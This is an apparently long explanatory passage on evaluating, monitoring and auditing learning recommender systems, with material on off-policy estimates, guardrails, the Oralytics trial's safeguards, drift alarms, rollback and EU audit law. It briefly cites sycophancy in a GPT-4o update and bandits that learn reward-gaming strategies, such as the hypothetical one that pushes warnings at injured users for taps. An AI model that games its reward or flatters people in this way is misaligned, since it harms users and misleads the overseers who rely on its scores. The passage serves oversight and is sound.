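The gain of two percentage points has a margin of error of about three, so the even split may be no better. The 15 clicks on B make up 60 per cent of the estimate, and a few more or fewer could easily have occurred by chance. Engineers measure the loss of precision with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For these 1,000 recorded visits, it is about 360. If the old policy had shown B on only 1 per cent of visits, each click on B would count 50 times, so one extra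 click would raise the estimate by five percentage points. The effective sample size would then be about 40.

The estimate therefore gets noisier the more the new policy differs from the old one, even though a company has most to learn about policies that differ from its current one. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) describes a further weakness in records made by a bandit. The bandit typically stops choosing an action for the kinds of user who respond badly to it, so its later records contain little data on that action for those users.

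### Messages that nobody has received

If the old policy never sent a message, there are no exposures to weight. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the estimate then leaves out exactly the reward that the new policy would get from such messages. Suppose the new policy shows A and B on 40 per cent of visits each and an untried message C on the other 20 per cent. The estimated click rate is 10 per cent, which counts only clicks on A and B. If C's true click rate is 15 per cent, C adds 3 percentage points, so the policy's true click rate is 13 per cent.

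In effect, the method assumes that untried actions earn nothing, so it underrates actions that would earn clicks and overrates those that would incur penalties. Suppose the exercise app loses a point whenever someone mutes it. One policy loses 0.1 points per message. Another loses 0.7, of which 0.6 comes from a new message that everyone who receives it would mute. The estimate leaves out the 0.6 and rates the two policies equal. Sachdeva and colleagues use the same figures to show that a learner can pick the worse policy even with unlimited data, because the records never contain responses to the new message.

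The weights should average about one, so checking their average is a simple way to spot problems. In the example with message C they average 0.8, because the records contain nothing about a fifth of the new policy's choices. Sachdeva and colleagues had good results from considering only policies that rarely take untried actions. This makes the estimates safer but limits the company to policies that resemble its old ones.

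### Capping the weights or adding a model

*Clipping* limits how much any one exposure can count. With a cap of 2, each click on B counts twice instead of five times, and the standard error of the estimate falls from 2.0 to 0.9 percentage points. But the estimate also falls to 8 per cent, below the old policy's 10.5 per cent, so the company would reject a policy that is probably better.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) also clips the weights, but its confidence intervals allow for whatever the discarded part might have contributed. They therefore remain valid even for actions that the old policy never took. These intervals can be very wide. In the example with message C, the interval would run from 10 to 30 per cent even before allowing for chance, because C's click rate could be anything from zero to 100 per cent.

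A *doubly robust* estimate starts with a model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. Suppose the model predicts click rates of 10 per cent for A and 12 per cent for B, and so 11 per cent for an even split. B got 15 clicks, three more than the 12 predicted. Each extra click counts five times, so together they add 1.5 percentage points and bring the estimate back to 12.5 per cent.

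Dudík and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are right. If both are wrong, it can be biased. For a message that nobody has received, the estimate is just the model's prediction. In this example the standard error falls only from 2.0 to 1.9 percentage points, because no model can predict very well whether a particular person will click.

### Comparing estimates with live results

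*Lessons on off-policy methods from a notification component of a chatbot* (Rome, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares such estimates with live results at Comcast, an American cable company. Comcast's support chatbot could greet a customer with a card about internet trouble, a card about television trouble or no card. The team used existing records to estimate the click rates of two new models, then ran both live for two weeks.

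Plain weighting gave estimates 42 to 91 per cent too low. A *self-normalised* version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of exposures, was accurate to within about 3 per cent on records from policies that chose partly at random. On records from a production policy with no randomness, its errors were 4 per cent for one model and 15 per cent for the other. In a separate check, records from an epsilon-greedy policy led to a severe overestimate.

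Two models are a small sample for judging a method. The chatbot's business rules also sometimes overrode the policy's choice, which made some of the recorded propensities wrong. The fully random policy produced good records, but more customers gave up on the chatbot under it than under any other policy, so Comcast gave it only about 5 per cent of traffic.

### Guardrails and staged release

An A/B test needs no weights, because some users actually receive the new policy, including any new messages. But *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) shows that A/B tests can pick the wrong algorithm more often than offline evaluation does, because an offline comparison judges both algorithms on the same records and some of the random error cancels out. If the company in the first example gave 500 new visits to each policy, the margin of error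 on the difference would be about four percentage points, compared with three from the 1,000 old records.

A *guardrail metric* is a measure that a team tracks to check that it doesn't worsen while they optimise another. If the exercise app's team tests a policy expected to raise taps, its guardrails might be the number of people who mute the app, delete it or complain. The team should decide before the test how much worsening it would accept.

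The people designing the test must also decide whether to release a policy unless the test shows harm, or only if the test shows that any harm is small. Suppose 10,000 users get the old policy and 10,000 get a new one, which raises the share who mute the app from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. A standard test for worsening would miss this increase about 60 per cent of the time. A *non-inferiority test* requires evidence that any worsening is smaller than an agreed margin. With a margin of 0.3 percentage points, it would pass this policy only about 17 per cent of the time, but it would also reject a harmless policy about 31 per cent of the time.

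*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends using both tests, because a policy can be clearly worse and still be within the margin. With a million users in each group, a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent would be both. Running the test for worsening as well protects against a margin that a team has set too wide.

In a *staged release*, the company gives the new policy to perhaps 1 per cent of users, then 5, then 25, and checks the metrics at each stage. If the team checked the accumulating results ten times using an ordinary test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 19 per cent. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) therefore uses a *sequential test*, which allows for repeated checks. In its framework, the release continues unless the test detects a significant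 difference. The test is least likely to detect a real difference in the early stages, when the fewest users have the new policy, so staging mainly limits how many people meet an obvious failure.

*AgentX* (2026) describes a recommender whose AI agents judge A/B tests. They block a change that causes severe deterioration, refer moderate warnings to people and only monitor some other measures. The design uses composite measures because letting any single indicator veto a change would discard too many useful changes. The risk is that a large enough gain in one measure could outweigh a harm in another.

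### Effects that come late

Tests usually last days or weeks, but some effects take longer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) followed users for weeks after a one-week field experiment in which an app showed some of them reminder videos. In the first week of the follow-up, app use was 12.8 per cent higher among people assigned to see the videos, and it was about 5 to 6 per cent higher in each of the next six weeks. Their night-time use was 87 per cent higher at first and still 22 per cent higher in the last week measured. A company that measured only total use would have judged the reminders a success, and a one-week follow-up would not have shown how long the increase in night-time use lasted.

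Waiting for the real outcome is slow. *Impatient Bandits* judged its live test partly by how long people spent with a show over 60 days, and reported the results six months after the test. An optimiser may also keep learning in the meantime, so a policy that passed its guardrails in March can be quite different by June, even though nobody has released a new version.

### When the fast reward points the wrong way

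A company that can't wait for the real outcome has to train and test on a faster signal. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, published in August 2026 by staff of the marketplace Thumbtack, examines how this goes wrong. Thumbtack wanted conversions, such as purchases or bookings, within 30 days, but its push-notification bandit learned from a same-day signal.

A fast reward, such as taps, can be positively correlated with conversions across users but negatively correlated across messages. Suppose 1,000 people receive each of two messages. The first gets 200 taps and 20 conversions, and the second gets 100 taps and 40 conversions. In both groups, most conversions come from people who tapped, so an analyst who compares users finds that taps strongly predict conversions. But a bandit that maximises taps will choose the first message, even though it produces half as many conversions.

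The Thumbtack team proposes five checks, which it tried on artificial and public data where it knew the right answer.

| Check | Question | What the trials found |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Do the messages that win on the fast reward also win on conversions? | The check caught a reward that led to half as many conversions as random choice |
| Need for context | Does choosing for each user beat always sending the best message? | A personalised policy beat random choice by 11.6 per cent when personalising had no real benefit |
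| Learnability | Does the reward arrive often enough to learn from? | Two rewards tied in a single offline estimate, but the more frequent one led by 50 percentage points early in a step-by-step replay |
| Honest intervals | Could the gain be noise? | On a fashion site's records, a model's interval of 0.438 to 0.474 per cent missed the true click rate of 0.420 per cent |
| Delay | When can anyone trust the result? | With rewards 14 days late, the bandit had not settled after 60 days |

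In the second row, the personalised policy did better only because it avoided the worst messages, and always sending the best message would have done as well. In the fourth row, the model's interval was about 20 times narrower than the intervals from weighting, which were wide enough to include the true value.

The evidence from the real marketplace is weaker. The same-day signal ranked the five messages in nearly the opposite order to conversions, with a correlation of about −0.8, but a random order would produce a correlation at least that negative about 7 per cent of the time. The correlation became positive when the fast reward used a longer window. With correct intervals, none of the candidate rewards did significantly better than the policy already in use.

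Thumbtack then deployed a reward chosen with the checks. Overall business results did not change, although a one-day reward would again have promoted messages that did poorly over 25 days. The team thinks this is because the messages in the segment with most of the conversions were too alike for any policy to gain much by choosing among them. It did not run the most direct test, which would assign some users to a bandit trained on the old reward and others to one trained on the new. So the alignment check works where the answer is known, and it is easy enough to be worth running, but nobody has yet shown that it improves a live system's results.

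### Unmeasured harms and mixed averages

A guardrail can catch only the problems that someone has thought to measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o update looked good in its live test, which did not measure sycophancy.

An average can hide a harm even when the test measures it. Suppose 2 per cent of users are injured, and the new policy raises the share of them who mute the app from 2 to 6 per cent while lowering it among everyone else from 2.0 to 1.9 per cent. The overall share falls slightly, from 2.0 to 1.98 per cent, so the guardrail metric shows an improvement.

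The team could test each group of users separately, but with 50 independent groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold would avoid most false alarms, but it would also make real harm to a small group harder to detect.

### Versions that learn from each other

An A/B test assumes that what happens to one user does not depend on which version other users get. Learning systems often break this assumption, because companies commonly train both versions on the same pool of records. If the new version explores and finds a good message, the old version learns from that result too. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*.

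Brennan and colleagues found signs in a large recommender that testing a new algorithm on some users can also change what others watch. The test covered 25 per cent of countries, and the new algorithm gave more prominence to recent content. In countries that kept the old algorithm, people whose tastes overlapped with those in the test countries also watched more recent content. The researchers caution that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

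Sharing data between algorithms can bias an online experiment enough to reverse its result. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, simulated several bandit algorithms choosing among 11 items with click rates from 5 to 15 per cent. When the algorithms shared their data, greedy ones outperformed Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy. When each learned only from its own data, Thompson sampling performed best and epsilon-greedy rose from last place to second.

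Greedy algorithms gain from sharing data because they learn from another algorithm's exploration without doing it themselves. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that a greedy learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of users when it runs alone, but stays below a fixed limit when it shares data with an algorithm that explores enough. A test with shared data then favours the greedy learner, and a company that launches it to everyone removes the exploration that made it perform well in the test. If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, the test still picks the better one.

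Li and colleagues suggest watching the average result across both groups during a staged release, as the apparent winner gets more traffic. If that average gets worse, the winner was probably relying on the other algorithm's exploration.

Keeping each version's data separate prevents sharing, but it leaves each version with less to learn from, which may reduce one version's performance more than the other's. Assigning whole countries to a version keeps most of the shared learning within a group but makes the results less precise. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) studies the related case where users in different groups affect each other, and tests selection methods that can leave every version unselected.

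Sharing records could also hide a harm. Suppose the new version learns that injured runners tap the warning, and the old version then learns this from the pooled records. More people in both groups would mute the app, but the guardrail measures the difference between the groups, which could stay near zero.

### A score is not a description

Off-policy evaluation and A/B tests estimate a policy's score but not its strategy, so an overseer who sees only these totals doesn't know which users are getting which messages. The estimate of 12.5 per cent, for example, combines clicks from all visits and doesn't record who would see message B. Rohde (2024), in *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice*, objects that an A/B test reduces each user's whole history to an aggregate, which gives engineers little guidance on what to build next.

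A developer could run the new policy on old contexts without sending anything, and count which messages each kind of user would get. This doesn't require reward data, so it works even for messages that nobody has received. But the developer would still have to guess which groups of users to count.

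## How is a running system watched and stopped?

A learning system keeps changing after launch, so its operator must keep checking it. One example is Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. In a trial in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024, a bandit algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt. The researchers have published accounts of the system's safeguards and faults, and an analysis of what it learned.

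### A bandit in a clinical trial

Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors and a phone app, and took part for 70 days. Every morning and evening, an hour before the person's usual brushing time, the bandit chose whether to send a prompt. It based each choice on the time of day, how well the person had brushed and how many prompts they had received over the past week, and whether they had opened the app the day before. It used a form of Thompson sampling and updated every Sunday on all participants' data. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) gives the trial's planned size as about 70 people, and 79 eventually enrolled.

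The reward was a measure of brushing quality in seconds, minus a penalty for some prompts. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes two penalties: one for prompting people who already brushed well and had received many prompts lately, and one for prompting anyone who had received too many. The designers had anticipated one unwelcome strategy, pestering people for small immediate gains, and penalized it before the trial began.

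Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their treatments in advance. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024), Trella, Zhang and colleagues count the algorithm as part of the treatment. They wanted to avoid adjusting it by hand whenever something looked odd, so they decided beforehand how the system should respond to problems.

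### Safeguards

The probability of a prompt always stayed between 20 and 80 per cent. Over a week of 14 decisions, a person could therefore expect between about 3 and 11 prompts, whatever the bandit had learned. The limits also kept the records useful, because an analyst who weights each result by the inverse of its probability never has to give one a weight above five (1/0.2). The drawback is that the bandit would still prompt a person one time in five even if prompts did nothing for that kind of person.

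Staff also checked daily how many prompts each person had received. They counted it as a serious problem if the bandit chose a prompt at all 14 decisions in a week, or at none.

Three fallbacks covered technical failures. First, the bandit drew up a 70-day schedule of prompts each morning, and the phone kept the latest copy in case the connection broke. The schedule used the current context for the first day and a partly guessed context for the rest of the first two weeks. After that, the chance of sending a prompt was fixed at 50 per cent. Second, if the bandit couldn't build a schedule properly, it used the 50 per cent chance for every decision. Third, if data arrived damaged or late, the system stored them but did not learn from them.

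*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system also saved contexts, actions, rewards, probabilities, software versions and random seeds. A *seed* is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same draws. An engineer can use these records to replay a single decision. She might find that a prompt had a 63 per cent chance of being sent one Tuesday evening, that the random draw was 0.41, and that the app therefore sent it.

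*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how replay can fail. In HeartSteps, a similar project that encourages physical activity, step counts sometimes arrived late and the algorithm used estimates instead. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, so nobody could reconstruct how the algorithm made some of its decisions.

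The Oralytics team colour-coded problems by urgency. A red problem could harm participants or ruin the data, and needed immediate attention. A yellow problem stopped the bandit from learning or personalising, which was less urgent because a fallback took over. A green problem needed only a written record, so that later analyses could allow for it.

### The faults

The table lists the faults that triggered a fallback, from the account by Trella and colleagues.

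| Date | Fault | People affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Bandit could not read its database | 1 | 50 per cent chance |
| 16–17 November 2023 | Bandit went down | 23 | Stored schedule |
| 17 November 2023 | Bandit could not read its database | 1 | 50 per cent chance |
| 25–30 November 2023 | Data on app use did not arrive | 1 | Data left out of learning |
| 15–16 December 2023 | Data on app use did not arrive | 1 | Data left out of learning |
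| 24–25 January 2024 | Bandit went down | 24 | Stored schedule |
| 21 February 2024 | Bandit could not read its database | 5 | 50 per cent chance |

The trial's growth caused one of the gaps in the data on app use. As more people joined, the bandit's requests exceeded a per-minute limit, and the program that supplied the data returned empty replies. An automatic check could not read these replies and emailed the engineers, who found a way to make fewer requests.

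Staff caught another fault when their dashboard showed that only a few participants had prompts scheduled on their phones. The bandit was working, but the program that passed on its schedules had not waited long enough to collect them all and had sent some people blank ones. Engineers fixed this on the next working day and recorded who was affected. Without that record, the data would have included undelivered prompts, which would probably have made prompts look less effective than they were.

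The table omits perhaps the most damaging fault, which was that the system saved seven participants' data incorrectly. The researchers had to leave all seven, nearly 9 per cent of the people enrolled, out of their analysis.

MiWaves, a 2024 trial of an app to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25, had similar safeguards. On the first day, the team removed some fraudulent participants, but they stayed on the bandit's list. Because of this mismatch, some people got decisions meant for others.

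The checks for too many or too few prompts never fired in either trial, which could mean that nothing went wrong or that the checks didn't work. In MiWaves, a check was supposed to fire if someone received prompts at more than 80 per cent of a week's 14 decisions (at least 12), and a matching rule covered too few. If every decision had been a coin toss, chance would have produced about six weeks with too many or too few prompts among 122 people over four weeks. The real probabilities may have varied in a way that made such weeks rarer. A team can test whether a check works by feeding it a made-up week of 14 prompts, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest stress tests of this general kind.

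All of these were system faults, not strategies the bandit had learned. The alarms check whether the system runs as its designers specified, so a working bandit with an unwelcome strategy would pass. Suppose the Oralytics bandit had learned to send most of its prompts to people who had brushed badly that week, and many of them felt ashamed and started to dread the app. The probabilities would have stayed within their limits and the data would have arrived, so probably no alarm would have fired.

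### Counting who gets what

To watch the strategy itself, an operator can track each action's share of exposures, over time and by group of users. Abensur, Lempel and colleagues (2019), in *Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe how Outbrain, which places recommendation panels on websites, checks the bandits that choose the panels' designs and the order of their contents. For each context, its engineers compare the shares in one ten-minute period with the shares an hour later, using a measure called *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

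divergence = the sum over actions of p × ln(p/q)

where p is an action's earlier share and q its later share. The result is zero if nothing has changed. They also check that similar contexts lead to similar shares, since a large difference between near-identical users suggests that the bandit has learned from noise.

Suppose the exercise app's warning goes from 20 to 60 per cent of messages among people who have suddenly stopped exercising, and stays at 20 per cent for everyone else. If the other four messages count as one action, the divergence for that group is

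0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.33

If the group makes up 5 per cent of users, the warning's overall share rises only from 20 to 22 per cent, and the divergence for the whole app is about 0.001.

Tracking by subgroup would therefore reveal the warning strategy soon after it formed, without any data on mutes or injuries. It would not show whether the strategy was harmful, and it would miss groups that nobody had defined. Listing the contexts with the largest changes can help find those groups, because an analyst can then look for what the users in them have in common. The counting takes little extra work, since most operators already log what they show. But tracking results by illness or race requires data that a company may not have or want to hold, which is why Meta's Variance Reduction System has to estimate race.

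A chatbot has no fixed set of actions, so its developer has to count features of its replies. Comparing the frequency of every word in replies from two versions would have shown that "bye" had almost quadrupled in Meta's aggressive version, even if nobody had suspected a problem with goodbyes. Word counts are less useful for detecting flattery, which can take many forms.

Developers can look for such patterns by using other models to classify conversations, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT and Sharma and colleagues did for Claude. To detect a new strategy, a developer would have to count the patterns regularly with the same classifier and record which version of the chatbot wrote each reply.

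### Drift alarms

A *drift alarm* alerts someone when a share moves too far from a reference value. If the limit is too tight, chance will set the alarm off too often, and if it is too loose, the alarm will miss real changes. Suppose 200 people in a group each get a message every day, and the warning usually makes up 20 per cent of those messages. Chance typically moves the daily share by about three percentage points. An alarm with its limit set at three times that amount would usually miss a real rise from 20 to 25 per cent, and with 50 such groups it would still give about one false alarm a week.

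A *cumulative sum* alarm, long used in factories, detects small but lasting changes by adding them up. It might leave out the first two points above the reference each day and go off when the running total reaches 15. With a reference of 20 per cent, a steady share of 25 per cent would add three points a day and trigger the alarm after five days.

Outbrain's hourly comparison shows whether a bandit has settled down, but it could miss a slow change. A share that rises by a tenth of a percentage point every hour goes from 20 to 44 per cent in ten days without a noticeable jump. The operator should also compare the shares with those on a fixed date, such as the day someone last reviewed the policy.

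However, a bandit's behavior normally changes, especially when the bandit is new. Outbrain's took about two days to start mostly picking the actions with the highest estimates, and an alarm would have been little use before then. Even after that, an alarm is only a reason to investigate, because the change may be the improvement the company wanted.

An operator can also put alarms on the context and the reward. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the maker of a fitness tracker may change how it counts steps without telling anyone. An app that relies on the tracker could then suddenly treat people differently, although neither their behaviour nor the policy had changed. An implausibly high score can set off the reward alarm, as it does for Meta's AI characters.

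### Keeping some people off the system

A *holdout* is a group of users whom the company keeps off a system for a long time, perhaps a year, to compare them with everyone else. The comparison can reveal slow effects that a two-week A/B test would miss, and the combined effect of many small changes that each looked harmless.

With ten million users, a 1 per cent holdout would contain 100,000 people. If 20 per cent of users normally quit within a year, the company could reliably detect a change of about 0.35 percentage points in that rate. If 2 per cent of users are injured, the holdout would contain only 2,000 of them, and their quitting rate would have to change by about 2.5 points for the company to detect it reliably. Even a clear difference wouldn't show which strategy caused it. The company also has to maintain an older system, and the people in the holdout miss any improvements for a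 year.

Oralytics had no holdout group, since all 79 participants used the bandit. Because the bandit chose partly at random, the researchers could compare similar moments with and without a prompt, but they could not measure the overall effect of ten weeks of Oralytics. They planned a randomised controlled trial for the next phase, starting in spring 2025.

A trial can include such a comparison from the start. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. Only one arm used a learning algorithm, which sent reminders when the person seemed likely to open the app within 30 minutes. Opening the app is a proxy for eating less salt, and comparing people in that arm with people outside it can help show whether pursuing the proxy reduced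 salt intake.

### Showing operators what a bandit has learned

The people who run a bandit are often marketers who don't know how it works. Maher, Gobbo and colleagues (2024), in *Designing an Interpretable Interface for Contextual Bandits*, built a dashboard for them at Metica, a company that uses it commercially. Its main measure is

value gain = the bandit's expected reward − its expected reward without one component

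The component can be an action or a piece of context. The software estimates the second term by off-policy evaluation. In a mobile game example, a 99-cent offer has a value gain of 17 cents, so the bandit earns 17 cents more per player than it would if it couldn't show that offer.

Such a display could show that one piece of context, such as the number of days since the last workout, accounts for much of a bandit's success, which should prompt someone to ask why. But value gain measures only reward. The exercise app's warning would have a high value gain because injured users tap it, so an operator who relied on the dashboard would have a reason to keep the warning. The estimates also become noisy when the bandit has rarely chosen the alternatives.

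Maher and colleagues tested the dashboard on three marketing professionals. None of them could correctly define the column that showed each offer's value gain, even after extensive prompting. All three said they would let the bandit keep running, based on a single figure for its overall improvement. All three also asked whether the results were statistically significant. Three people are too few to judge a design, but the result suggests that people can't always use the explanations they are given.

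An explanation can also describe a pattern that is only noise. After the Oralytics trial, Trella and colleagues tested whether the bandit had learned when prompts help. They built a simulation from the 72 participants whose data were usable. For each of 16 situations, they made prompts useless in that situation and reran the bandit 500 times. If the bandit in the trial had ended up much more confident than it did in these reruns, it had probably learned a real pattern.

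The results were mixed. The bandit had apparently learned that prompts help in the evening if the person has brushed badly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that they don't help in the morning if the person already brushes nearly ideally, has received more prompts and has opened the app. A third pattern seemed to show that prompts help in the morning if the person has brushed badly, received more prompts and not opened the app, but the reruns often produced the same pattern by chance. This check requires a good simulation and tests only the situations that someone selects.

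Oralytics was unusually easy to explain, because all participants shared one policy with only a few inputs. In the team's simulations, this policy also did slightly better than a design that learned a separate policy for each person and was harder to inspect. The shared policy produced an average of 69.7 seconds of good brushing, compared with 69.4 for the separate ones.

### Reading individual cases

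People can notice problems that no automatic check covers. For example, testers thought a GPT-4o update felt off, and staff spotted the blank schedules. The main weakness of human review is that random samples rarely include rare harms. An operator is more likely to find them by choosing cases from the groups whose messages have changed most or whose rewards are unusually high.

For a messaging app, a reviewer should see everything that one person received over several weeks, because twenty warnings to someone who hasn't exercised for a month look quite different from a single warning. Reading 200 of these histories at three minutes each would take ten hours, so a company could do this every week. The bigger problem may be privacy, since the histories describe real people's habits and sometimes their health.

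### Limiting what a bandit may try

An operator can also restrict the learning itself. A *conservative bandit* explores only as long as its total reward stays close to what an existing policy, the *baseline*, would have earned. Suppose the baseline earns 10 taps per 100 users and the company accepts a shortfall of at most 10 per cent. Over the first 1,000 users, the baseline would earn about 100 taps, so the bandit can lose up to 10 of them. If a new message might get no taps at all, the bandit can send it to at most 100 of those users. As evidence grows that the message gets taps, the bandit can send it more often. The limit on the shortfall holds with high probability, and it applies to the running total, not to each user.

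Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, restrict which policy the system may use. Their algorithm, SEA, starts by running the baseline and learns a new policy from its records. It calculates a range of plausible average rewards for each policy and switches only if

lowest plausible reward of the new policy ≥ highest plausible reward of the current one

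The ranges narrow as records accumulate. Suppose the current policy sends two messages equally often, with tap rates of 8 and 12 per cent, and the new policy always sends the better one. With the settings that Jagerman and colleagues used, SEA would need about 14,000 exposures before switching to the new policy. The Oralytics trial involved only about 11,000 decisions, so a small service might wait a long time for an improvement.

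Jagerman and colleagues prove that, with these settings, SEA has at most a 10 per cent chance of switching to a worse policy at any given time. This is weaker than their claim in the summary that SEA never performs worse than the baseline. Over many checks, the chance of at least one bad switch could exceed 10 per cent, but the ranges are cautious, so the true risk at each check is probably much smaller.

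In both methods, "safe" means only that the average reward doesn't fall below the baseline, or falls only slightly below it. A policy that earned more taps by sending warnings to injured runners would count as safe, and SEA would switch to that policy once it had enough data. An operator could apply the same rule to mutes or complaints, but the rule would then miss the same problems that a guardrail metric misses.

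### Stopping and going back

A fallback has to be acceptable for everyone who might receive it. In Oralytics, a 50 per cent chance of a prompt about toothbrushing was a reasonable default. If the exercise app chose at random from its five messages, it would still send some warnings to injured people, so a plain reminder or no message would be a better fallback.

A fallback can also interfere with a shutdown. In Oralytics, each participant's phone stored 70 days of prompts so that an outage would not interrupt them, and fetched a new schedule only when the participant opened the app. Switching off the bandit would have left the old schedules running. Anyone who had stopped opening the app, perhaps because the prompts annoyed them, would have kept receiving prompts unless the team had another way to cancel them. Operators should therefore test the off switch separately from the fallback.

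In a *rollback*, the company returns to an earlier version of the system. For ordinary software, restoring the old code may be enough, but a learning system also has a model and the data it learned from. Oralytics refitted its model every Sunday on all the data since the trial began. If engineers had restored an earlier model but kept faulty data, the next update would have brought the problem back. They would also have had to remove the faulty records, which is possible only if someone recorded when the fault began and whom it affected.

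If the problem is a strategy, even removing the records may not help. The injured runners' taps were real, and as long as a tap counts as success, the bandit is likely to find the same strategy again. The company has to change something people control, for example by subtracting points when someone mutes the app or ruling out the warning for anyone who has suddenly stopped exercising.

Rolling a system back to an earlier version may restore that version's own problems, as happened when OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update. A rollback also doesn't undo the effects the system has already had on users, such as the lasting changes in whom people followed on X.

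## What can regulators and outside researchers verify?

An operator can look up what its system showed any user, and often how likely the system was to show it. Outsiders usually can't, so they must infer the system's strategy from what users see. Researchers do this with scripted test accounts, histories that users donate and browser tools that rearrange a feed. Regulators can also demand internal records.

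### Accounts that follow a script

A *scripted account* is an account that a program operates by fixed rules. Researchers might open 40 new accounts on a video app and split them at random into two equal groups. Accounts in the first group watch every dieting video to the end and skip the rest, while those in the second watch the same number of videos, chosen at random. Suppose that after 500 videos, dieting makes up 30 per cent of the first group's feed and 4 per cent of the second's. Since the accounts differ only in what they watch, the gap shows how the system responds to watching. The researchers need many accounts per group because exploration and luck can give two identical accounts different feeds.

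The result describes how the platform responds to a script, not what a person would experience. A script never gets bored or upset and never closes the app, so it may follow one line of recommendations further than most people would. It also tests only the behaviour that somebody thought to program, so a strategy that targets injured runners would show up only if some accounts acted like injured runners. The system might also treat scripts differently from people without anyone planning it, because an account that never messages a friend is recognisable.

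### Donated histories and altered feeds

European data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them, and researchers can ask users to donate these files. The files record what real people saw over months or years, including people researchers would not have thought to imitate.

Establishing cause from donated viewing histories is harder. A donor whose feed filled with dieting videos may have started a diet first and gone looking for them. That explanation is less likely if the videos increased before she had searched for any or lingered on one, but often the videos and her interest in them will have increased together. Viewing histories also don't normally include propensities, the probabilities with which the system chose each item, so researchers can't use them to correct for the system's choices. And if 2 per cent of users are affected, 1,000 donors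 would include only about 20 of them, or fewer if those people are less willing to share their histories.

Researchers can use browser tools to test effects on people by randomly assigning what participants see, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X with their extension. Such an experiment doesn't show why the platform ranked the posts as it did, and browser extensions generally don't work inside phone apps, where people do much of their scrolling. The platform also keeps learning during the experiment. If participants see fewer hostile posts, they click on fewer, and the platform may start sending fewer. The measured effect then includes both the tool's change and the platform's response to it.

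### Internal records

A company's own records can settle much more. They may include the reward, the weights on different signals, A/B test results and the propensities, which are the system's probabilities of showing each item. They can also show what staff knew.

Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review at TikTok. The company had kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok assigned people to this group at random, comparing the group with other users would show whether the changes worked, but no outsider could make that comparison. Withholding such changes can also leave people exposed to harm. The control group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of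 videos about sadness and suicide, although his death alone can't establish whether the changes would have helped him.

Records also have limits, because the company decides what to measure and usually compiles the figures, as Meta did for Guidehouse's reviews.

### How quickly does an audit go out of date?

An audit describes the system as it was during the test. The European Commission opened its TikTok investigation on 19 February 2024 and published its findings on the app's main feed on 6 November 2026, 991 days later. A recommender retrained nightly would have gone through almost a thousand versions in that time.

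Some findings last longer than others. If an auditor finds that the exercise app sends warnings to injured runners, the bandit may have switched to another strategy within a month. If the auditor finds that the app counts taps and ignores mutes, that stays true until a person changes what the app counts, and it is a reason to expect similar strategies later. Auditors can also repeat the same scripts every few months, but they couldn't tell from a changed result whether engineers had altered the code or the system had learned something new. To find out, they would need the company to keep old versions of the model and its data.

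### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*). Four of the act's articles are most relevant to what regulators and outside researchers can verify.

| Article | Duty |
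|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include testing and adapting the recommender |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year, then act on its recommendations or explain why not |
| 40 | Give regulators data and explanations of how algorithms work, and give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks |

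Article 34 lists four categories of "systemic risk", a term the law doesn't define: illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, threats to democratic processes and public security, and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being. Under Article 40, researchers who want internal data must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. A national regulator decides whether to approve them. If a request would expose trade secrets, the platform can ask for changes to it. Researchers who meet some of the same conditions can also access public data.

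These duties are an imperfect fit for a learning system. Article 34 requires a new assessment when the company launches an important feature, but an optimiser can develop a new strategy between yearly assessments without any launch. The platform also chooses and pays its own auditor.

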